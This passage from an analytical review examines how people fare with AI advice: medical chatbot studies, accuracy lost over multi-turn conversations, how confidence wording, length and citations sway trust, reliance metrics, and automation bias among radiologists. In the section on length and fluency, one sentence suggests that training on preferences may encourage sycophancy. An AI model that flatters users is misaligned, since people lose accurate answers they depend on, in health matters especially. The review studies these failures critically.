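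The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). More than 40% of the control group named one, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Across all four groups, 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and the wrong choices tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

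The fall from 94.9% to 34.5% probably overstates how much worse people do with the model than the model does alone. The scoring had no penalty for wrong guesses, so it favoured long lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition may well name more. This scoring bias doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, whose members also typed short answers.

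The course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one. It also matters more to the patient, since someone who goes to hospital for the wrong reason still gets seen. On this measure, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time, roughly 13 percentage points better than people, and for Llama 3 the gap between the model and its users was too small to rule out chance. Even if every user had passed on every detail and followed the model's advice, about 44% of the choices would still have been wrong.

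### What users left out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. In one such conversation, a participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

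The Star's reprint of a *New York Times* article, *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), reports that about half the mistakes appeared to result from user error. If this figure comes from the 16 transcripts in which users began with an incomplete account, it goes beyond the evidence, because those transcripts don't show how many errors a complete account would have prevented. With only 30 transcripts in the sample, the share of incomplete openings among all the conversations could plausibly be from 36% to 70%.

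Calling the omission a user error also assumes that users should have known what to include. Patients don't have to know what to tell a doctor, because the doctor asks. Andrew Bean, who led the study, told the *Times* that chatbots should ask too, and that users should not have to write a perfect question.

Missing information may not explain all of the early loss either. When the researchers prompted the models directly, they asked them to name the relevant conditions. A user who types "Do I need to go to hospital?" might get sound advice that names no condition, and that conversation would count as one in which the model failed to suggest a relevant condition.

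### What the model did with similar messages

Two participants had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a stroke with bleeding around the brain). Both described a very bad headache, a stiff neck and pain from light to GPT-4o. One got the reply that it might be a migraine or tension headache and advice to rest in a dark room, while the other got advice to go to the emergency room.

The messages differed slightly. The participant who got the right advice said that the headache had come on suddenly and was "the worst headache ever", and also asked what to do. The other described a "terrible headache" but did not say how it started, and a sudden onset is an important clue to this kind of bleed.

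But the shorter message still described a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis. GPT-4o mentioned meningitis to the user it sent to hospital. It could have asked the other user when the headache began, or warned that these symptoms together needed urgent attention. Instead, it suggested a harmless cause and advised seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. A user with no medical training could not have known that one more word would have changed the advice.

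Bean told the *Times* that "very, very small words make very big differences". The pair of messages doesn't quite establish this, because LLMs usually choose their words with some randomness, and the same message can get different replies. One reply to each message doesn't show whether the wording or chance made the difference, though either would be bad for the patient.

In other transcripts, the user gave the model enough information and it still made mistakes. Twice, a model gave a correct answer, then added incorrect ones when the user supplied more detail. Twice, a model focused its response on a minor term in the user's message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency line, to a participant in a British study.

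### What users did with the answer

Each conversation included an average of 2.21 possible conditions. Only 34.0% of the models' suggestions were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers. The users' own judgement therefore added less than 5 percentage points over picking at random from the models' suggestions.

This is not very surprising, because a person choosing between gallstones and indigestion needs to know which symptoms separate them, and someone who knew that would have had less need of the chatbot. The model can leave the user with a choice that the model is better placed to make. The control group may have had an advantage, because health websites typically list the symptoms of each condition, and readers can compare these with their own. Bean and colleagues did not test this explanation.

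Some users narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Others corrected the model despite having no medical training. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone, one participant led it to the right conclusion. But in this experiment, participants didn't make such corrections often enough to do better than a search engine.

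People who used a model also did not learn how little it had helped. Participants in the GPT-4o group did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming the condition, yet after the task they were more likely to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes. Few of them could have known how their results compared, since a person who uses only a chatbot never sees what a search would have found.

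### Why exam scores and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often cite a model's score on medical exam questions as evidence that it is ready for use. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions from the study's scenarios. MedQA is based on medical licensing exams, and the models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' score on naming conditions, and in 26 it was higher than their score on the course of action. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

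The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the human results, so they did little to predict which scenarios would cause trouble. Part of the reason may be noise, as some scenarios had very few matching exam questions (only six for tinnitus). But participants in the experiment also missed correct answers when they forgot to mention relevant facts or discarded the model's suggestion. Neither can happen in an exam, because the question states the facts clearly and the model's own choice is scored.

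Simulated patients did much better than the real participants, although testing with them seems closer to real use. Bean and colleagues replaced each participant with a copy of GPT-4o, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. They also varied much less than the real participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never.

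The simulation did not reliably predict which scenarios people would struggle with. In scenarios where the simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing a course of action, real GPT-4o users scored only about 3 points higher. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions showed no visible relationship, although ten scenarios per model are too few to rule out a modest one.

An LLM playing a patient reads the scenario and restates it in simpler words, which LLMs do well, so it may pass on details that a person would leave out. Telling the model to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge, so it may also recognise a good suggestion that a layperson would miss. Simulations can still show how a model reacts to a particular kind of message, and Zuo and colleagues used them this way, with simulated patients who already had a diagnosis in mind. But simulations are a poor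 guide to how often people send such messages or what people do with the reply.

Developers can make simulated users withhold more information. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator for producing training conversations in which a lay user's first message discloses minimal, partial or full information. The developers based the proportion of each on 10,965 real health conversations with chatbots. These conversations might give models practice with incomplete accounts like the 16 that Bean and colleagues found, but they don't address what people do with a correct suggestion.

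Scores for the model alone can also mislead an organisation that uses the harm formula. If a clinic estimated p from the models' exam results or from their 94.9% score on the scenarios, it would expect far fewer errors than its patients would end up with. It needs the error rate of the answers people reach with the model, which Bean and colleagues could measure only by recruiting people.

### What happens when the details arrive one at a time

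The seven users who added symptoms later might have done better to put everything in the first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), models did much worse when the same information arrived over several messages.

The researchers took instructions that models could already follow and split them into pieces. One was a word problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives the other facts one message at a time. The answer is 5 hours, because Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour after melting. A model that answers before the last message, which mentions the melting, will give 3 hours and then have to abandon that answer.

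Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including maths, code and summaries. Splitting an instruction across messages lowered scores by an average of 39% relative to giving it all at once. GPT-4o, one of the models Bean and colleagues used, fell from 93.8% to 67.9% on the maths problems. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when the same pieces were listed in a single message, so the rewording does not explain the drop. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to lower performance.

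Models mostly became less consistent, and only a little less capable. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th percentile). Good runs scored about 16% lower than good runs with a single message, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. The same facts could therefore lead to a right or a wrong answer depending on how the conversation happened to go.

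Laban and Hayashi trace this to several habits of the models. The models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their earlier answers even after new facts contradict them. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages and write long replies, which bring in more assumptions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the problem comes from a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, not from a lack of ability. The two explanations are closer than they may seem, since the good runs show that most of the ability is still there.

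This complicates the advice that chatbots should ask more questions. Questions bring out missing facts, but the answers arrive in later messages, where models handle them less well. In a test on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the original instruction and 59.1% when the instruction was split across several messages. Adding a final message that restated everything raised the lower score to 76.6%. The old wrong answers were still in the conversation, which may be why the score did not recover fully.

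Starting a new chat avoids that. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that, when a conversation has gone wrong, the researchers advise having the model summarise all the requests and then pasting the summary into a new chat. The user needs to read the summary before pasting it, in case it includes something the model assumed. The summary will also lack any symptom the user never mentioned.

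### Have newer models stopped losing the thread?

The same article reports that Laban and his team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks adapted from the same collection. Average accuracy was 91.7% when one message contained the whole task and 55.4% when the user revealed it gradually. The table shows the results for three of the newer commercial models.

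| Model | Maths | Code | Database queries | Software actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% → 77% | 96% → 93% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% → 73% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 42% | 98% → 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% → 65% | 97% → 88% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |

The code results show that the loss isn't inevitable. The database results look odd, though. Five of the eight models scored 42% or 43%, despite differing a good deal in strength. This suggests that some of the loss may come from how the test splits the request or scores the final answer. These results also aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Chen and colleagues scored only the last reply, while Laban and Hayashi gave credit for a correct answer at any point.

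Real users also ask for clarification and change their minds. When Chen and colleagues added two clarifying questions that left the task unchanged, average accuracy fell by another 4.4 points. When the user instead proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy was 8.1 points lower than in the plain split version, and many of the new errors contained the rejected idea. Similar errors may occur when a patient writes "maybe it's just stress, no, forget that", although nobody in the experiment was asking about their health.

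The closest medical evidence is *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' follow-up questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may simply be harder than opening ones, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole fall.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that giving the model documents to search does not remove the problem either. Some systems found the right evidence but failed to use it in conversations of several messages, though at least one model performed nearly as well over several messages as with one.

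### Would people do better with the models of 2026?

The main objection to Bean and colleagues is that the models they tested date from 2024. A spokesperson for OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the company had retired the version of ChatGPT in the study and that current models are significantly better at health questions. According to OpenAI's data, current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Without the starting rate, it is hard to know how often they ask one.

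Better medical knowledge in the models can't be the main remedy for users' failure to name relevant conditions, because the 2024 models on their own already named one 94.9% of the time. It could improve their advice on the course of action, which was right only 56.3% of the time. If the models asked more follow-up questions, that could reduce the errors caused by users' incomplete descriptions of the case. Neither change would necessarily help users recognise a correct suggestion in a list of wrong ones.

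Choosing the right level of care still seems difficult. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to figures quoted in *CARE-Bench* (2026), the product recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, reports that the product told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product. This objection is reasonable because the test used written cases and no lay users, but Bean and colleagues found that real users made the results worse.

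Records of actual use don't show steady improvement. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share of health conversations with high-risk answers rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. People may have come to trust the models and brought more serious problems to the newer ones, which would raise the risk even if the models were improving. The histories also can't show what would have happened if the same people had used a search engine.

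Randomised evidence from lay users is more encouraging, but it concerns preparation for a doctor's appointment rather than diagnosis. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google's health app offered to 5,960 US adults. It compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an AI agent that led people through set steps. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient and about as safe. Participants who used the agents were also more likely to feel prepared. This suggests that a tool can take over some of the work of deciding what to mention. But the control group also had a chatbot, and feeling prepared does not show that participants knew what was wrong or how urgent it was.

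None of these studies shows whether people with a 2026 model would beat people with a search engine, and no known study has repeated the original experiment with current models. A useful repeat would again record how often the right answer appeared in the conversation and how often it appeared in the user's final answer. If newer models ask better questions, the right answer should appear in more conversations, but whether it reaches the final answer depends more on how the models present it. If a model gave one firm recommendation instead of two or three possibilities, users would probably miss fewer of its correct answers, but they might also follow it more readily when it was wrong.

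## What makes people believe a wrong answer?

Someone who asks a chatbot about gallstones or a notice period usually can't judge the reply by its content. Instead, they judge whether it is right by how fluent and long it is, how sure it sounds, and whether it gives reasons or cites sources.

A cue, such as a citation, tracks accuracy if it appears more often on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and cites a source for 60 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. An answer with a citation is then right 92% of the time (60 of 65), and an answer without one 57% of the time (20 of 35). If the model instead cites a source for three-quarters of its right answers and three-quarters of its wrong ones, an answer with a citation is right 80% of the time, the same as any other answer, and a reader who trusts it more because of the citation is mistaken.

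### Sounding sure

An LLM assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and these carry some information about whether the answer it chooses is right. Readers normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches readers. They put multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and trivia questions to a small version of GPT-4o, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer. The 301 participants then read the questions with the models' answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

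For a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The default explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure of, and the models got only 50% to 55% right, so a reader who expected a more typical performance would look overconfident. The 59% figure doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

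In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the underlying probability. Readers gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident, which is sensible but misleads them when the wording doesn't match the probability. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports using confidence displays as a remedy.

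Judging the model more accurately did not improve participants' own answers. On the exam questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants had only their own knowledge to fall back on, whereas someone at work who reads "I am not sure" can check the contract.

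The hedges that models add unprompted help only a little. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues on missing details, about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a reader who relies on hedges to spot errors will miss most of them.

### Length and fluency

A long, detailed answer from a person is some evidence of knowledge, because someone who hasn't read a contract will struggle to write a page about it, whereas an LLM can write that page even without access to the contract.

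Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations as well as their wording. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Readers trusted the long explanations most and the bare statements least, but the extra words did not help them judge whether an answer was right. Their estimates favoured the right answer over the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference that is probably noise.

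The researchers suggest that training on people's preferences contributes to this because people tend to prefer longer answers, but they did not test this explanation. Such training may also encourage sycophancy.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, give examples of what reviewers miss in longer answers. Three evaluators graded replies from four chatbots over three rounds without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. On a question about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386. The evaluators tended to reward dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or led nowhere. One evaluator marked down a clear and complete answer for being "too brief", so a preference for length can also lower the scores of correct answers.

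In the last round, the questions were about things that did not exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes as if there were something to compare them with. None of the evaluators reported this contradiction, although they knew the purpose of the study.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that people get worse at recognising errors as text becomes more fluent. Their examples fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because the researchers never measured fluency, and they changed both the questions and the grading forms between rounds. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and they disagreed widely. When they scored the relevance of one travel plan that lacked a train timetable, one gave the lowest score, one the middle and one the highest. The study shows that attentive academics can miss errors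 in polished text, but not how often they do.

### Two fractions for reliance

A reader's stated trust doesn't show whether they will act on a wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured behaviour instead. They take appropriate reliance to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results without this ability.

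To detect it, researchers can record a person's answer before and after the advice, and count only the cases in which following the advice changes whether the person is right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the two standard measures, which come from a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues. The first is relative AI reliance:

RAIR = (cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right)

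The other is relative self-reliance:

RSR = (cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong)

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. A person who switches in 60% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, has a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 40%. In all three cases the two rates add up to 100%. A higher sum means the person switches more readily when the advice is right than when it is wrong, and the amount above 100% is the difference between the two switching rates.

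### Giving reasons

Unlike length, an explanation could help a reader by exposing a faulty step. It could also just make the advice more persuasive, which would raise RAIR and lower RSR.

The second pattern appears in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). When explanations included examples, RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher than with explanations that only listed features of the case, and RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than with no explanation. The ranges are so wide that the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

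In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When most of the advice is right, following it more often raises people's appropriate reliance score even if they are no better at judging when to follow it.

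Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made reliance worse, and six found no clear effect. The format of the explanation may account for some of this variation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested three formats on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. A control group had no AI help. The other groups each saw one format: GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

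| What GPT-4 gave | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Agreement with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 209 words | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

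The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Agreement with the list means giving the same diagnosis as its first item.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. The comparison with the list supports this, and the two formats were about equally long, so length can't explain the difference. They suggest that five named options may make a list look complete, so physicians stop considering others. But radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis, so there is no sign that the reasoning itself helped them catch errors.

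Part of the gain probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, but this also excluded the cases where the help mattered most. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the output was correct.

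The radiologists also don't seem to have needed sound reasoning to agree with a diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step explanation contained an error, they agreed with the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when both were right. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the explanation.

These agreement rates come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and the set varied by format. The radiologists gave no diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's, so a match could mean they followed it or made the same mistake on their own. For the same reason, the experiment can't provide a RAIR or an RSR. The radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, so asking users which they like would not have identified the format with the best results.

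### Citing a source

A citation gives the reader a place to check the answer. Many readers trust the answer more without checking.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, others one or five. For 87 of the 197 who saw citations, the links came at random from other people's questions. Because chance decided who saw citations, and the software looked for links only after ChatGPT had answered, a citation gave participants no information about whether ChatGPT was right. They still trusted the cited answers more, though five citations raised trust no more than one did.

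Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, so they took some account of relevance. They checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and a check meant just holding the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. When they checked random links, their trust in the answer averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citation. This suggests that even a glance at an irrelevant address cancels the trust a citation adds, although people who looked may have been more sceptical to begin with.

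*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similar link. Participants who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. Even so, a reader who looks only at a source's web address can miss a wrong answer. The address only shows whether the source is about the right subject, and a source on the right subject may still not prove the claim.

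### Physicians who read the citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) made physicians look at an AI system's sources before giving a final answer. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, passes the best passages to an LLM (Llama 4 Scout in this experiment) and shows which passages its answer cites. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

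The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Another 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong.

Overall, RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%. Their sum is about 129%, so the physicians were much more likely to switch when CORA was right than when it was wrong. This pattern changes when the cases are split by whether the physician judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

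| Physician's view of the citations | First wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer (RAIR) | First right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, physicians who had been right gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases. When no citation seemed to support it, they did so in 2 of 25. Physicians abandoned 23 right answers in all, six more than these 17. The counts imply that in those six cases, CORA agreed with the physician's right answer and the physician changed it anyway.

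The denominators of 23 and 25 are small, so the 95% intervals are wide. The interval for the RSR of 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%, and the interval for the RSR of 92.0% runs from 79.2% to 100%. The intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 57 points.

The cause of the difference is harder to establish because the researchers did not assign support at random. Physicians who were sure of their own correct answer may have been more likely both to find fault with the citations and to keep that answer. Those who had already started to agree with CORA may have read the same passage as support. The instructions asked physicians to judge the citations separately from CORA's answer, but they had already seen that answer. To test whether the citations caused the difference, researchers would need to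 show different physicians the same wrong answer with stronger or weaker citations.

The overall gain has a similar problem, because every physician got a second look at the question and there was no group without CORA. A second look alone may have done little, since in the 44 decisions where both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, no physician ended up with the right answer. But CORA's wrong answer may have held them back, and those questions may have been unusually hard.

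The experiment may also have made the citations look better than they would in a clinic. The researchers used only questions for which CORA's search had judged its sources sufficient, less than half of the original set. The software highlighted the sentences relevant to the question, without taking CORA's answer into account. The highlighting saved reading time but may have made a passage about the right disease look like proof of the answer.

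### A useful shortcut that also sells wrong answers

One interpretation of these results is that relying on the cues is a reasonable shortcut. Nobody can verify everything, and a cue that usually accompanies right answers will improve decisions on average even though it sometimes fails. On this view, people who use advice have to accept occasional mistakes.

Citations that looked supportive usually accompanied right answers, so a physician who ignored them would have lost useful information. For 192 questions, Chanda and colleagues had three physicians rate the citations and took the majority view. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least one citation supported its answer and on 65.8% of the others. In the disagreements where the physician saw support, switching to CORA's answer corrected 93 wrong answers and lost 15 right ones.

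The other reading is that the cues are a hazard because they also lead people to believe wrong answers. The percentages for the 192 questions imply that CORA got 24 wrong, and that 11 of those had a citation that most raters thought supportive. When physicians saw support, they switched in 77% of the cases where CORA was right and 65% of the cases where it was wrong. It was wrong in only 23 of these cases, so the 12-point gap could be chance. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that physicians could tell right advice from wrong once the citations looked good.

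Both readings fit the data, because the case for the shortcut rests on all the answers, most of which were right, while the case for the hazard rests on the wrong ones. The detection rate, d, in the harm formula depends only on the wrong answers. A clinic that looked only at the rise in accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% would therefore have no warning that d was low for errors with convincing citations.

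Even if the cue is a hazard, the counts don't show that physicians should have followed CORA less. When no citation seemed supportive and only one of them was right, CORA was right in 50 cases and the physician in 25. Physicians lost 33 of those 50 right answers by dismissing CORA's advice, compared with 15 they lost by believing wrong advice with strong-looking citations. The counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of all 736 decisions, so physicians who copied every answer would have done better than the 82.6% they achieved. They couldn't have known this at the time, and copying every answer would work badly with a less accurate system or on questions where the search finds little.

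The hazard could become relatively more important as models improve. Suppose a better search corrected the 13 wrong answers whose citations looked weak and left the 11 that looked well supported. CORA's error rate on the 192 questions would fall from 12.5% to 5.7%. Suppose also that a physician who starts with the right answer sees each of the wrong ones, and that physicians keep their answers at the rates in the table. They would give up about 8 of 24 right answers before the improvement and about 7 of 11 after it. The error rate would fall by more than half, but the number of right answers given up would fall by only about an eighth, because d would drop from 66% to 35%.

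## Do expertise and training protect people from wrong AI advice?

All the users of the dermatology system CORA were physicians, but when it was wrong they still gave up about a third of the answers they had first got right. An employer who wants staff to catch more AI errors could hire people with more subject knowledge, teach staff how LLMs fail, or have them practise checking. In the contract example, the lawyer who negotiated the deal knows that the notice period is 90 days. A colleague who has taken a course on AI knows that summaries sometimes contain invented numbers, but not that this one does. A colleague who has practised checking knows which clause to open and does so without being asked.

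Subject knowledge has the best evidence, but it protects people only partly. In one trial, all the doctors had taken a course on AI, and this did not stop them from following wrong advice. The medical trials did not test whether practice at checking AI advice helps.

### What experience is worth when the suggestion is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what looked like a new AI system. The system was fake and involved no LLM; the researchers chose the suggestions themselves. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

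| Radiologists | Chose the right category when the suggestion was right | Chose the right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study whose very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the field. When the AI's suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference, so a hospital that assessed its staff on those cases would have had little reason to prefer a veteran to a beginner. When the suggestions were wrong, veterans chose a wrong category 55% of the time, compared with 80% for beginners. Replacing beginners with veterans would therefore have reduced wrong choices in these cases by about a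 third.

Nobody in the experiment read mammograms without suggestions. The right suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column, so wrong ones did less harm than the often-quoted fall from 80% to 20% implies, though how much less is unknown. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the share of wrong suggestions was also far higher than in clinical systems.

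In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable when they worked alone and 23.3% when they saw the alarm. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Each figure rests on only 30 readings, but the results suggest that expertise can sometimes protect people completely against false alarms.

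Expertise and training seem to protect people less when the AI misses something than when it raises a false alarm. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71% without AI and 39% with it. An expert can check a false alarm against the image and dismiss it, but finding a cancer the AI missed requires searching the whole image as carefully as if the AI were not there.

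People can also know the right answer and not act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors saw breast images alongside risk estimates from an LLM, some of them wrong. When trainees categorised an image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases. They chose the wrong category but the right plan only 4.3% of the time. More teaching on how to read the images would not have prevented the first kind of mistake, because the trainees had already read them correctly.

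### Why experts can still gain from advice that sometimes misleads them

The results were very different with a real system in ordinary use. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support (again not an LLM). With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and they correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

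MASAI and the sham system can both be right, because the overall effect depends on how often the advice is wrong. Let *a* be a person's accuracy alone, *r* their accuracy when the advice is right and *w* their accuracy when it is wrong. If a share *p* of the advice is wrong, their accuracy with advice is (1 − p)r + pw. This is higher than their accuracy alone as long as

p < (r − a) ÷ (r − w)

Dratsch and colleagues did not measure accuracy without advice (*a*), so suppose that beginners working alone would have been right 65% of the time and veterans 75%. Beginners would then gain from the advice as long as less than about 25% of it was wrong, and veterans as long as less than about 20% was. The limit is lower for veterans, even though they are much better at resisting wrong advice, because they gain less from right advice. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that wrong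 advice is no more common on hard cases.

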